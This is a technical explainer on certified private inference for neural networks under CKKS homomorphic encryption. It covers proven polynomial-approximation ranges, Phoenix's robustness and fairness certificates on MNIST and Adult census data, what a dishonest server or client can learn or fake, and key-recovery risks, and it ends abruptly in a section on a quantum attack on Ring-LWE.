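The altered images still look like normal digits and photographs. For the credit network, the search found only three successful attacks.

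For 46.7% of the photographs, the search found a version that pushes a value outside an interval in the unencrypted polynomial network. Kern and colleagues ran the encrypted circuit on only some of the successful MNIST attacks, and every one they tested produced arithmetic errors. The photographs would probably cause errors too, but the experiment did not establish how many would. The rate also reflects a change of dataset and a deliberate search, so it does not mean that nearly half of ordinary photographs would fail.

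### Proving that no neuron leaves its interval

The remedy replaces observed ranges with proven ones. It builds the polynomial network one layer at a time:

1. Fix the set of valid inputs, for example all images whose pixels lie between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate the range of every neuron in the first layer. A neuron that computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 from two pixels always lies between −0.5 and 2.5.
3. Fit a polynomial to the activation function over that range and calculate its largest error. Suppose the activation is ReLU and the error is at most 0.1. ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2.5, so the polynomial's output lies between −0.1 and 2.6.
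4. Use these wider output ranges to bound the next layer. A neuron that triples this output lies between −0.3 and 7.8.
5. Fit the next polynomials over the new ranges, and continue to the end of the network.

Simple interval arithmetic like this soon gives ranges that are far too wide, because it allows all neurons to reach their extremes at once, even when no single input could cause that. Kern and colleagues instead use an existing network verifier, α-CROWN. They add an extra input to each activation's output in the original network, let that input take any value up to the polynomial's largest error, and run the verifier on the result. The real polynomial error is always one of those values, so the verifier's ranges also cover the polynomial network. This is the core of their proof that no valid input can cause an overflow.

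A second calculation bounds how far the polynomial network's output can differ from the original's. It tracks the difference between the two networks through the layers. Each layer's weights multiply the difference carried over from the previous layer, and each polynomial adds its own error. Bounding each network separately and subtracting would give a loose bound, because it would compare the two networks' outputs on different inputs.

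Proven ranges are wider than observed ones, so a polynomial of the same degree fits less closely. To compensate, Kern and colleagues train the original network with a penalty on large weights, which keeps the ranges narrow. They also fit a separate polynomial to each neuron's range, which takes no more computation because CKKS can multiply each slot by a different coefficient. Finally, they use GELU because polynomials approximate the sharp corner in ReLU poorly. The error for ReLU shrinks only in proportion to 1/degree, while the error for GELU shrinks faster than exponentially until it reaches the limits of the computer's precision. By degree 40, the observed error of GELU with proven ranges was no higher than that of ReLU with sampled ranges on the digit network and the smaller of two aircraft networks.

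### Errors, depth and running time

The proven error in this table is the most that any output can differ from the original network's for any valid input.

| Network | Polynomial degree | Original performance | Polynomial performance | Proven error | Observed output range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit applications | 27 | 72.25% | 72.25% | 0.000004 | −4.5 to 2.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 119 | 98.93% | 98.93% | 0.0003 | −18.9 to 25.0 |
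| Photographs, small | 247 | 69.56% | 69.50% | 0.93 | −13.9 to 17.2 |
| Photographs, deep | 247 | 77.28% | 75.13% | 18.64 | −14.7 to 20.3 |
| Aircraft parts, small | 119 | 527.89 (squared error) | 527.93 | 3.87 | 1.0 to 634.8 |
| Aircraft parts, large | 119 | 699.21 (squared error) | 686.50 | 9.28 | 0.4 to 615.8 |

The attacks that had succeeded on the sampled designs all failed on the certified ones. The bound on the output is useful for only some of the networks, however. If every logit can change by up to e, the polynomial network is certain to choose the same class as the original only when the original's top two logits differ by more than 2e. For digits, this threshold is 0.0006, which nearly every image should exceed. For the deep photograph network, it is 37, more than the distance between the highest and lowest logits observed. The proof still rules out overflows in that network,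 but it doesn't guarantee the same class for any of the observed images. Accuracy also fell by about two percentage points.

The aircraft networks predict how long a component will last. The larger one has 10,300 neurons, more than any other network in the experiments. Both have a multiplicative depth of 61, compared with 53 for Phoenix's whole MNIST computation. An encrypted prediction on an Apple M5 Max took 91 seconds for the smaller network and 158 for the larger one. Much of the depth comes from the activations. A polynomial of degree 119 uses eight levels and one of degree 247 uses nine, whereas Phoenix's learned square function uses two. Deeper networks would need bootstrapping, which the method does not yet include.

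The proof covers the polynomials but not the random errors of CKKS. In the experiments, these errors were tiny, at most about 0.1 on an aircraft network whose outputs run into the hundreds. Manino (2026) warns in *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference* that they might still cause overflows, and proposes bounding their probability as future work. The proof also assumes that the input is valid. A client could encrypt a pixel with a value of 1,000 without the server seeing it, but this would spoil only the client's own result.

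### From LiGAR to certified circuits

The method developed over three papers. The first, *Certified Private Inference on Neural Networks via Lipschitz-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Manino, Magri and colleagues, 2023), introduced a procedure called LiGAR and the idea of treating each polynomial's error as an extra input to the network.

LiGAR starts from the largest output error that the designer will accept, δ, and looks for the cheapest polynomials that respect it. For each neuron i it calculates a local Lipschitz constant Lᵢ, the most that the output can change per unit of error at that neuron. If εᵢ is the error allowed there, the output error is at most the sum of all the Lᵢεᵢ. The degree that a polynomial needs is roughly Cᵢ/εᵢ, where Cᵢ depends on the neuron's range. LiGAR therefore solves

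minimize Σ Cᵢ/εᵢ subject to Σ Lᵢεᵢ ≤ δ.

The best εᵢ is proportional to √(Cᵢ/Lᵢ), unless the neuron reaches a separate cap on its error. For example, if two neurons have the same range but errors at one affect the output four times as strongly, the best εᵢ for that neuron is half that of the other.

The ranges and Lipschitz constants depend on how much error the network has to tolerate. LiGAR starts with a large error allowance, solves the problem, reduces the allowance and repeats, usually 20 to 30 times.

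Manino and colleagues tested a worst-case method on an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, using 1,000 training images and small regions around them. They permitted an output error of 0.01, but the largest error they observed on test images was between 14 and about 1,800 times smaller than this limit, depending on the size of the regions. They concluded that such caution was a major obstacle to using worst-case methods for private inference. They measured these errors on a simulation of the approximated network because polynomial-fitting software became unstable at the required degrees.

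The second paper, *Certified Error Analysis of Homomorphically Encrypted Neural Networks* (Kern, Manino and Sinz, 2026), was presented at a conference in July 2025. Its tool, ZonoPoly, computes ranges and output differences with zonotopes, geometric shapes that represent how the uncertainties in different neurons depend on each other. ZonoPoly handles only fully connected ReLU networks. The first paper's 2026 method adds stronger verifiers, convolutional layers and smooth activations such as GELU. On an MNIST network that both support, the newer method's proven error bounds are about 1.2 times smaller, so the larger practical gain probably comes from supporting GELU.

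### Could an input overflow Phoenix?

Kern and colleagues do not test or cite Phoenix, so applying their attack to it is an inference.

Phoenix's activation layers are not vulnerable in the same way. Their learned square function is part of the trained network rather than an approximation of another function, so it has no interval outside which it becomes inaccurate. Its values can still become too large for CKKS, but only if they exceed the modulus.

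Argmax does have a limited input range, because its sign polynomials need differences between −1 and 1. If the gap between two logits is 1% too wide, 1.01 enters the first round of g₄. The first three rounds turn it into 1.12, 7.0 and about 1.8 billion, and the MNIST network uses six rounds. Since the logits of all 128 voting copies share a ciphertext, one copy with out-of-range logits could destroy all the votes.

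An attacker would search for an image that widens the gap between the largest and smallest logits. Phoenix's designers ran a similar search when they set the range, so this is harder than attacking a network whose designers only recorded ordinary values. Kern and colleagues' search also needs the network's weights, which a Phoenix client does not have. Without them, an attacker would have to work with a copy of the model or learn from repeated queries. The attack would probably produce a meaningless answer and leave the hospital without a certificate. Forging a certificate for a chosen class would require much finer control.

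Proven ranges could remove this weakness for Phoenix's small MNIST network. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so the proof would have to allow a tiny chance of failure. Each of the 32 hidden units computes a weighted sum of pixels, and the noise adds a normal random number to it, with a standard deviation that is easy to calculate from the weights. The server computes 5,120 such sums for its 160 noisy copies. The chance that noise moves any of them by more than 6.5 standard deviations is about one in 2.4 million. Within those limits, the company could calculate the most each hidden unit could add to the gap between two logits, then add up these maximums.

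The resulting limit would hold for every valid image, including a tampered one, and could replace the estimated failure rate of the range condition. It would also be wider than the present range, perhaps by a large factor. Extra rounds of g₄ could compensate, but they would add depth. Logits can nearly tie whatever their range, so the guarantee would still depend on an estimate for the difference condition.

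### An accurate circuit can give an unstable prediction

Kern and colleagues certify that two networks give nearly the same output for the same input. This does not limit how much either network's output can change when the input changes, so an encrypted circuit that matches a fragile network exactly is just as fragile.

The guarantees of accuracy and robustness combine most simply when the original network has a known Lipschitz constant L, as in *LipNeXt*, so that the gap between its top two logits determines the certified radius. The client sees only the polynomial network's gap, which may differ from the original's by 2e. After a change to the input, the two gaps may differ by another 2e. The radius for the encrypted network is therefore

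R = (gap between the top two decrypted logits − 4e) / (√2 · L).

With L = 1, a gap of 0.7 and the digit network's error of 0.0003, the radius falls only from 0.495 to 0.494. With the small photograph network's error of 0.93, no image with a gap below 3.72 would get a certificate. The error e would also have to include a bound on CKKS noise, and the client would have to see the logits. The method would also require training a network with both a small Lipschitz constant and activations that polynomials can approximate closely.

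With randomized smoothing, the polynomial network can serve directly as the base classifier. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any base classifier, so how closely the polynomials imitate the original network affects only accuracy. The certificate does require the encrypted circuit to evaluate the polynomial network correctly on every noisy copy of the input. Kern and colleagues' proof doesn't yet cover noisy copies, because noise moves pixels outside the range from 0 to 1. Their circuits also output logits and leave argmax to the client. Counting votes on the server would require proven ranges for noisy inputs and for every comparison in argmax, and a bound on how many votes near-ties could change.

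## Phoenix's fairness certificate on census income data

Phoenix can also certify that a prediction about a person is individually fair. This guarantee has the same form as local robustness but uses a different measure of distance. Ordinary distance weights every pixel of an image equally, but a one-year difference in age between two loan applicants is not equivalent to a one-level difference in education. Jovanović and colleagues therefore give each attribute its own weight and test the method on census records.

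### From similar people to a weighted distance

The weights come from a list of thresholds that Jovanović and colleagues call the similarity constraint. The threshold θᵢ is the smallest difference in attribute i that makes two people dissimilar when everything else about them is equal. In the experiment it is 2 for age, presumably in years, and 1 for education level. The distance between two people x and x′ is then

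d(x, x′) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²/θᵢ²,

which is the ordinary squared distance once each attribute is in units of its threshold. Squared distances can violate the triangle inequality, but Dwork and colleagues do not require it of a similarity measure.

Jovanović and colleagues set the constant L in the fairness condition to 1, so anyone with d(x, x′) below 1 must receive the same decision as x. In terms of the change δ = x′ − x, the requirement is

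F(x + δ) = F(x) whenever √(Σ δᵢ²/θᵢ²) < 1.

This is local robustness with a radius of 1 and a weighted norm. The table below applies it to a 40-year-old with education level 10, assuming all other attributes are equal.

| Other person | d(x, x′) | Covered by the certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Age 41, level 10 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Age 42, level 10 | 1 | No |
| Age 41, level 10.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | Yes |
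| Age 41.5, level 10.75 | 0.56 + 0.56 = 1.13 | No |
| Age 41, level 11 | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 | No |

The certificate covers two people who differ only in age if the difference is less than two years. If they also differ in education, the differences add up, so a pair can fall outside the guarantee even though each difference is below its own threshold. Census records contain whole years and whole education levels, so as far as these two attributes go, the certificate covers only pairs of the 40-year-old and someone aged 39 to 41 with the same level of education.

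### Noise in proportion to the thresholds

To certify the weighted distance, the server adds noise to each attribute i with a standard deviation equal to its threshold θᵢ, so age gets twice as much noise as education level. Dividing every attribute by its threshold gives the noise a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and turns the weighted distance into the ordinary one, so the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies unchanged. The required radius is 1, so the winning class needs a probability above Φ(1), or 0.841.

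Jovanović and colleagues rely on a more general theorem from *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020). It allows Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix Σ, which lists the variance of the noise in each attribute and how the noise in different attributes is related. If p is a lower bound on the probability of the top class, the smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same for every δ with

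√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) < Φ⁻¹(p).

With independent noise of variance θᵢ² in each attribute, the left side is the weighted norm √(Σ δᵢ²/θᵢ²).

Only the noise and the passing count differ from the procedure for images, and noise of unequal size takes no extra computation.

#### Rescaling the noise

The required probability of 0.841 is high, but stronger noise lowers it. If the server multiplies every standard deviation by s, a given difference between two people becomes s times smaller relative to the noise. The required probability falls to Φ(1/s), but the network has to classify noisier records. Jovanović and colleagues tried several noise levels and chose one that requires a probability of 0.709, or 0.719 with the usual allowance of 0.01 for wrong votes. Since Φ⁻¹(0.709) is about 0.55, s should be 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

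In describing this step, the paper mistakenly says that one can multiply the covariance matrix by a factor κ and divide the radius by the same factor. By the theorem in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, the radius should be divided by √κ, because a covariance matrix contains squared standard deviations. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) proves a certificate for unequal noise through a similar change of units, and its argument leads to the same rule.

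If the experiment followed the paper's wording literally, it multiplied the covariance by 1.8 instead of the required 3.3. The certificates would then reach only 74% of the intended distance, and the age threshold would be about 1.5 years instead of 2, which still covers a one-year difference. The reported settings are not enough to determine whether this happened, because the paper gives only two of the thresholds and does not state the units of the network's input attributes.

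### Results on the Adult dataset

The experiment uses Adult, a standard dataset for research on fairness. According to the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, it contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, including 16,281 for testing. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Jovanović and colleagues used only the dataset's six continuous attributes and trained a two-layer network with the same design as the one for digits.

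The network predicts the right income class for 81.6% of people, and Phoenix certifies 95.7% of its predictions as fair. If the smoothed classifier is about as accurate as the network, at least 14% of people receive a fairness certificate for a wrong prediction. About three quarters of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a model that always predicted the lower class would be right about 76% of the time, only about 6 percentage points below the network. All of that model's predictions would also pass the fairness test.

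The total error bound is 0.0014, the lowest of any Phoenix network. The statistical test contributes 0.001. The estimates for the range and difference conditions contribute the remaining 0.0004, which is their combined value when a test set of this size contains no violations. As with images, the bound is an average, here over people like those in the test set.

A certificate takes about 7 minutes, half as long as for a digit. A census record is so short that 1,024 noisy copies fit into one ciphertext. The server uses one ciphertext for the vote and another for the guess, so two passes through the network classify 2,048 copies. For a digit, five passes classify only 160 copies. With a threshold of 0.719, a prediction passes if the guessed class gets about 781 of the 1,024 votes, or 76%. Without the rescaled noise, the class would need about 907.

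Argmax is also simpler with two classes because it needs only one comparison. Jovanović and colleagues drop three of the eleven rounds of sign polynomials, which reduces the total multiplicative depth from 53 to 41.

#### Agreement with plaintext

Jovanović and colleagues compared Phoenix with the plaintext procedure as they had for images, using a simulation for the whole test set and real encryption for about 100 hand-picked people.

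| | Simulated | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision as plaintext | 99.97% | 100% |
| Same vote counts | 98.42% | 95% |
| Same guessed class | 99.89% | 100% |
| People with a logit out of range | 0% | 0% |
| People with two logits too close | 29.41% | 58% |

For this network, two logits are too close if they differ by less than 0.0072 on a scale of 360. With only two classes, they are always the top two, so every near-tie can distort a vote.

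Even so, the simulated decision differed from the plaintext one for only about five people in the test set. As with images, one wrong vote out of 1,024 can change the decision only when the total is near the passing count. The sign polynomials also often push a near-tied vote most of the way to the correct side, and the client's rounding removes the remaining error, so 29% of people had a near-tie but fewer than 2% had a wrong vote count. The encrypted runs had more near-ties because about a third of the people in that sample were abstentions, whose noisy copies tend to lie close to the boundary between the classes.

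#### Would a linear model be enough?

*Individual Fairness Revisited* (Yeom and Fredrikson, 2020) had already used randomized smoothing for individual fairness, without encryption. In one test on five numerical attributes from Adult, its neural network came within 1.5% of the accuracy of logistic regression, a linear model.

This suggests a much less demanding way to certify fairness on such data. A linear model predicts the higher class when a weighted sum w · x + b is positive. Its decision is the same for everyone within the similarity constraint if

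|w · x + b| ≥ √(Σ wᵢ²θᵢ²).

The server can calculate the right side in advance and the left side with one encrypted weighted sum. The client then decrypts the sum and compares the two sides. This approach would need no noise, vote or argmax, and the only errors would come from CKKS. However, the client would learn the exact score and could work out the weights after a few queries. Nobody appears to have compared this approach with Phoenix, which has the advantage on data where a linear model is not accurate enough.

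### A guarantee for one person's neighbourhood

Phoenix certifies fairness only for pairs of similar people that include the person who submitted the record. A guarantee for all such pairs would be nearly useless for yes-or-no decisions. If any two people who differ only by one year of age must receive the same decision, then a 20-year-old must be treated like a 21-year-old, who must be treated like a 22-year-old, and so on, until everyone with otherwise identical records gets the same decision.

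Yeom and Fredrikson avoid this problem by returning probabilities instead of decisions. They prove that, with suitable Gaussian noise, the probabilities any two-class model gives two people differ by at most the weighted distance between those people. But they point out that the guarantee no longer holds once argmax is applied to the probabilities. For example, argmax approves an applicant with an approval probability of 0.501 and refuses one with 0.499.

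Phoenix applies argmax and abstains for people too close to the decision boundary, so similar people can still be treated differently. Suppose the smoothed classifier favours approval for an applicant with probability 0.8. The applicant gets about 819 of the 1,024 votes and a certificate. For someone a year older, the probability could be as low as 0.71, which gives about 731 votes and an abstention. The certificate is correct, because the smoothed classifier would approve both, but the first applicant is approved immediately while the second waits for human review. If the lender acts on the original network's output in such cases, the guarantee does not apply, because it covers only the smoothed classifier.

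### Who decides which people are similar

Jovanović and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting the attributes. They say a data regulator should choose the thresholds in practice and treat that choice as a separate problem, though critics of individual fairness regard it as the main one. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) argues that defining the similarity measure would itself require solving a difficult fairness problem. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues more sharply that treating like cases alike is an empty principle until someone has decided what makes cases alike.

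In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) writes that the need for such a measure has kept individual fairness out of practical use, and proposes learning an approximate one from a human arbiter's judgements. This assumes the arbiter knows the field and has no explicit biases. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) questions whether any practical measure would be valid, because people disagree about what similarity means and some relevant aspects of a life are subjective. Yeom and Fredrikson suggest finding a measure under which an existing model is fair, then asking whether that measure is reasonable. Phoenix would suit this approach fairly well, since the server can send the thresholds unencrypted with each answer, which lets anyone dispute them.

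Even with a good measure, a model can be unfair. Räz (2022) proves in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* that someone can change a fair scoring system to harm a chosen group and still satisfy the definition. The simplest method lowers everyone's score by the same amount. Differences between people stay the same, but a group whose members were mostly just above the passing score now mostly fails. Another method reverses the order within a range of scores. For the range from 50 to 60, it turns 52 into 48 and 58 into 42, and lowers every score above 60 by 20. No two people end up further apart, but the stronger candidates in that range now rank below the weaker ones.

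Räz's proofs concern scores rather than the decisions Phoenix certifies, but the first method still applies. A lender could raise its cutoff to exclude such a group, and Phoenix would still certify every refusal far enough from the new boundary.

### Race, sex and differences between groups

The Adult network does not receive race or sex, because they are categorical. Changing only those entries in a record therefore cannot change the prediction, whether or not it is certified. Other attributes can still act as proxies for them. If women in the data work fewer paid hours on average, a model that relies on working hours will assign more of them to the lower income class. A certificate for one woman compares her only with people who work nearly the same hours. As *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes, individual fairness does not compare people who are not similar.

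Including such attributes would require a different method, since Gaussian noise makes little sense for a category. The server could, for example, replace the entry for sex with each possible value in turn, run the test each time, and certify the decision only if every run passes with the same class. Jovanović and colleagues do not try this approach, which would multiply the computation by the number of combinations.

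Phoenix certifies individual rather than group fairness because individual fairness can be seen as a stronger guarantee. A model that treats certain groups equally may still discriminate against smaller subgroups or single people. Individual fairness also suits encrypted prediction because a server can test it on a single encrypted record, whereas group fairness depends on the decisions for many people.

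The stronger guarantee for individuals does not imply equal results for groups. Dwork and colleagues prove that individual fairness guarantees similar rates of favourable outcomes for two groups only if the groups are close under the similarity measure. They measure closeness by the Earthmover distance, roughly the average distance members of one group would have to move to match the other. When groups differ widely in education or working hours, every member of both can hold a valid certificate while one group receives far fewer favourable predictions. Phoenix could also abstain more often for a group with many members near the decision boundary, and those cases would go to human review. Jovanović and colleagues do not report predictions or abstentions by race or sex.

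## What the client and the server learn in Phoenix, and whom they must trust

A Phoenix certificate is a statement the company makes about its own model. The company can inspect that model in full but cannot read the client's data. The client must trust the company about everything except the client's own data. The table shows what the company, the client and an eavesdropper on the network each see when a hospital submits a scan.

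| | Client | Server | Eavesdropper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Yes | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Model | No | Yes | No |
| Smoothing noise | No | Yes | No |
| Votes | Only how far the guessed class is above or below the passing count | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Verdict | Yes | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Radius and total error bound | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the server sends them unencrypted |

Encryption protects only the client's data and whatever the server computes from it. The model's weights and the noise stay hidden from the client only because the server doesn't send them. Jovanović and colleagues state that they do not aim to keep the model or its training data private.

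### The privacy theorem and its three attackers

Jovanović and colleagues consider three attackers:

- A semi-honest attacker on the server runs Phoenix as specified but tries to learn the client's input.
- A semi-honest attacker on the network reads the messages between client and server, also to learn the input.
- An active attacker on the client's side alters the input, before or after the client obtains it. This attacker also stands for natural measurement errors.

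Under the privacy theorem, a passive attacker on the server or the network who has a realistic (polynomial) amount of computing time cannot tell two different inputs apart, even with access to everything on the server.

This promise is stronger than saying that nobody can reconstruct the scan. Suppose an employee of the company has copies of two scans, one healthy and one showing a tumour, and knows that the hospital sent one of them. The employee still cannot do noticeably better than a coin toss at guessing which. Encrypting both copies and comparing them with the upload doesn't help, because CKKS encryption is random and the same scan produces a different ciphertext each time.

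The proof relies on the server holding only the client's ciphertext and public keys, the company's own data, and values it has computed. An attacker who could tell the inputs apart could therefore break CKKS, whose security depends on the hardness of the Ring-LWE problem.

Only the reliability theorem, which bounds the probability of a false certificate, involves the attacker who alters the input. Neither theorem covers a server that departs from the protocol or a client that tries to copy the model.

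### How a dishonest server could cheat

After decryption, the hospital has a class, a vote margin, a radius and an error bound, but it cannot check any of them. A ciphertext contains no record of the operations that produced it. Anyone with the public key can encrypt, so the server could even make up an answer and encrypt it, and the hospital would decrypt it as easily as a genuine one.

A company that wanted to save computation or issue more certificates would have subtler options. For the MNIST network, which should use noise of σ = 0.5 and require 112 of 128 votes for a radius of 0.34, these include:

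- **Another model.** A network with a hidden layer half as wide takes 628 seconds per image instead of 856. Its certificates might be valid, but they would describe a different model from the one the company advertised or a regulator approved.
- **Less noise.** With σ = 0.25, the same 112 votes support a radius of only 0.17. With no noise at all, the 128 copies are identical, the vote is unanimous and every image gets a certificate.
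- **Repeated noise.** The server could draw noise of the right strength once and add it to every copy. The vote would again be unanimous.
- **A lower threshold.** If the server subtracts 100 from the vote counts instead of 111, an image with 105 votes gets a margin of 5 and a certificate. The honest margin is −6, which means abstention.
- **An invented error bound.** Checking the total error bound requires the model and a set of test images, and the client has no access to the model.

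The privacy theorem helps the client somewhat here, because the server cannot tell a test query from a real one by its content. A hospital could submit the same image several times. If the top class has a true probability of 0.8, an honest server's vote count varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 4.5 votes. A server that adds no noise would return a margin of 17 every time.

An auditor with a copy of the model could compare the server's answers with its own vote counts. If the server cheated on a random 5% of queries, 60 test queries would have a 95% chance of including at least one dishonest answer. At 15 minutes per image, the test would take 15 hours. But a server that recognizes the auditor's account can answer it honestly and cheat other clients, and it can also add random variation to a forged margin.

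*RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) considers dishonest clients a more realistic danger than dishonest servers, because a service has many clients, only one of whom needs to cheat, but a single provider, which has access controls and a public reputation to lose. This argument is reasonable for a large cloud company, but the risk to its reputation deters the company from cheating only if someone can detect the cheating.

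### Proving that the server ran the agreed computation

Verifiable FHE adds a proof of correct computation to the encrypted answer. With Phoenix it could work as follows:

1. The company publishes a commitment to its model, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. The client encrypts its input and uploads it as usual.
3. The server computes the answer, along with a proof that it applied the committed model and the agreed steps to this particular ciphertext.
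4. The client checks the proof and then decrypts the answer.

The server can produce the proof without the secret key, because the proof concerns operations on ciphertexts. The proof would reveal whether the server used another model or a lower threshold. A zero-knowledge proof would also keep the weights hidden.

A server could choose convenient noise for the smoothing and still carry out every operation correctly. To prevent this, the client and server could generate the noise from a seed to which both contribute. The client would have to upload its ciphertext before learning the seed, because the smoothing theorem requires noise that is independent of the input. The error bound would need a separate check, for instance by an auditor who runs the model on test images.

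The main obstacle is the size of the ciphertexts. In the version of CKKS that Phoenix uses, the modulus is a product of primes, and the server stores a separate remainder for each prime. With 53 levels there are 54 primes, so a fresh ciphertext contains 2 × 131,072 × 54 remainders, or about 14.2 million. Multiplying it once by a plain list of weights takes at least that many modular multiplications, or about 18,000 for each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, and the proof must cover all of them. A rotation takes considerably more.

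The type of arithmetic adds to the work of producing a proof. Many proof systems calculate modulo a single prime, so they have to simulate calculations modulo 54 other primes. They also handle rounding poorly, and CKKS rounds every time it rescales. Producing a proof usually takes far more computation than running the steps it covers, and Phoenix already needs 15 minutes per digit without one.

Trusted hardware offers a check that takes less computation. A secure processor can sign a statement of which program it ran, and the client can verify the signature almost instantly, but the client must trust the processor's manufacturer. A client willing to do that might also let the processor decrypt the scan and run the model without FHE, which would be much faster.

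### What the answer reveals about the model

Most encrypted inference systems return the logits, from which a client can learn a lot about the model. For example, if the model is linear with two inputs and returns the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, a client can recover all three constants with three well-chosen queries. A neural network is harder to copy, but every query still returns several precise numbers that depend on its weights.

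Some systems use the softmax function to convert the logits to probabilities under encryption. According to Jovanović and colleagues, earlier research showed that this offers no meaningful protection. The logarithm of the ratio between two of these probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits, so the client can recover the logits up to a constant added to all of them.

Phoenix applies argmax on the server, so it returns no logits, but the version Jovanović and colleagues built returns the vote margin. For the MNIST network, the rounded answer can take 1,281 values, so a query yields at most about 10 bits of information. Ten logits, each accurate to one part in a million, would contain about 200 bits. The network has roughly 25,000 weights, so a client would need very many queries to copy it exactly.

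An approximate copy might need far fewer queries, because a client can train its own network on the answers it receives. The margin helps with this, because a client that knows the passing count can work out the guessed class's share of the 128 votes. That share estimates the probability of the class with a standard error of at most 4.4 percentage points. Submitting the same image 100 times reduces the error to at most 0.44 points and takes about 25 hours.

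For the MNIST network, hiding the margin should take three more rounds of g₄ and one of f₄, which would raise the multiplicative depth from 53 to about 69.

Even this would not guarantee model privacy. The client can look at the decrypted values before rounding them, and the small errors in those values depend partly on the server's operations and weights. The server could hide this dependence by adding much larger random errors to its reply, provided they are still small enough for the client to round correctly.

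#### Clients that manipulate predictions

Besides copying the model, a client can misuse its answers by querying it repeatedly to find an altered input that gets the prediction the client wants. Xue and colleagues study this attack. In their example, a face recognition system controls access to a building or computer, and an ordinary user wants it to recognize them as an administrator.

Their attack works on encrypted inference systems that return logits, the raw output of the network's last layer. It needs 3 to 8 times fewer queries than earlier black-box attacks, which use only a model's answers. This figure compares attack methods, so it does not show how much harder the task would be without logits. The experiment does show that encrypting the input does not protect the company against a client that can read precise scores.

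Xue and colleagues defend against the attack by adding random noise to the scores. An attacker who makes a small change to an input can no longer tell whether a small change in the score came from the input or from the noise. If the true difference between two scores equals the standard deviation of the noise, the noisy difference has the wrong sign 24% of the time. For a true difference a tenth as large, this rises to 47%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

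Noise added to the input largely disappears in the polynomial activations of an encrypted network. Noise added to the output has its full effect, but if its mean is zero, a client could average it away by repeating a query. RobPI therefore adds noise with a nonzero mean in the last two layers. It also trains the network with noise to make the defence more effective.

RobPI reduced the success rate of attacks by about 92% and increased the number of queries they needed more than tenfold. These results apply only to the attacks tested, and a better attack might do more damage. Unlike Phoenix, RobPI does not give a certified radius.

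The vote margin in Phoenix is also a score, so a malicious client could try to follow it in the same way. Sampling error would hide small changes in the margin, and no alteration within an image's certified radius can change the smoothed classifier's prediction. If Phoenix abstains on an image, that image has no certified radius, but the client still receives its margin.

### When the client has to report the result

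The privacy theorem assumes that decrypted values never reach the server. A hospital can keep its diagnosis private, but a loan applicant has to share the decision with the lender to get the loan. Sharing decrypted values requires care with CKKS, because Li and Micciancio discovered an attack that uses them to recover the secret key. Jovanović and colleagues mention the attack briefly, noting that it does not apply when the client shares nothing.

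A CKKS ciphertext consists of two polynomials, c₀ and c₁. The secret key is a third polynomial, s, and decryption computes

c₀ + c₁ · s = m + e,

where m is the encoded message and e is the small error that makes CKKS secure. The lender already has c₀ and c₁. If it also learns the exact value of m + e, then s is the only unknown in the equation, and the lender can normally solve for it. With s, it can decrypt the applicant's original upload and read the whole financial record.

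The same thing happens with single numbers in arithmetic modulo 101. Let c₀ be 7, c₁ be 40 and s be 3. Decryption computes c₀ + c₁s = 7 + 120 = 127, which leaves a remainder of 26, the message 25 plus an error of 1. If the lender learns 26, it subtracts 7, solves 40s = 19 and gets the correct key, 3. If it learns only the message, 25, the same steps give 40s = 18 and the wrong key, 56. In this example the lender could also try the numbers next to 25, but a Phoenix ciphertext has 131,072 coefficients, each with its own error, which is too many to guess.

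An applicant can therefore report "approved, with a certificate" without risk from this attack. The applicant can also safely report the vote margin after rounding it to a whole number, provided the errors are far below one half. Software that passes on the unrounded values, perhaps in an error log or as evidence for an auditor, could expose the key. Adding fresh random noise to those values before releasing them would protect the key.

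A malicious lender could learn more from the report without attacking the key. It could return an encryption of the applicant's age instead of the vote margin. A 40-year-old would decrypt the number 40, mistake it for an ordinary vote margin, and reveal their age by reporting it. Even if the applicant reported only yes or no, the lender could learn whether their income exceeds an amount it chose. A proof of correct computation would prevent this, so verifiable FHE would protect the applicant's privacy as well as the validity of the certificate.

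The lender cannot see what the applicant decrypted, so a refused applicant could claim to have been approved. An auditor with the secret key could check the claim, but could also read the applicant's record if they had the encrypted upload. A zero-knowledge proof of correct decryption would confirm the result without revealing the key. Applicants could also use a new key for each application, so that a leaked key exposes only one record, but they would then have to repeat the encryption setup each time, which took up to 15 minutes in the experiments.

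### What protects the ciphertexts

If the client reports nothing, its privacy depends on the hardness of Ring-LWE. In simplified form, the public key consists of a random polynomial a and a second polynomial

b = a · s + e,

with all coefficients taken modulo a large number Q. Without the error e, anyone could solve for the secret key s. With it, the best known methods take far too long if N (the number of coefficients) is large enough for the chosen Q. A larger Q makes the problem easier when the errors stay the same size. Phoenix needs a Q of about 2,700 bits for its 53 levels, and a modulus of that size requires a large N, in this case 2¹⁷. Jovanović and colleagues give the security level as 128 bits, which means that the best attack known when they chose the parameters should take about 2¹²⁸ operations.

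#### The quantum attack of November 2026

For very large parameters, Anthropic's quantum algorithm solves some versions of Ring-LWE much faster than cryptographers had thought possible. It applies to power-of-two cyclotomic rings, in which the number of coefficients, n, is a power of two and Xⁿ equals −1. CKKS normally uses these rings too, with n written as N.

CIRG gives the running time, leaving out less important factors, as

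n^(poly(k) · log n),

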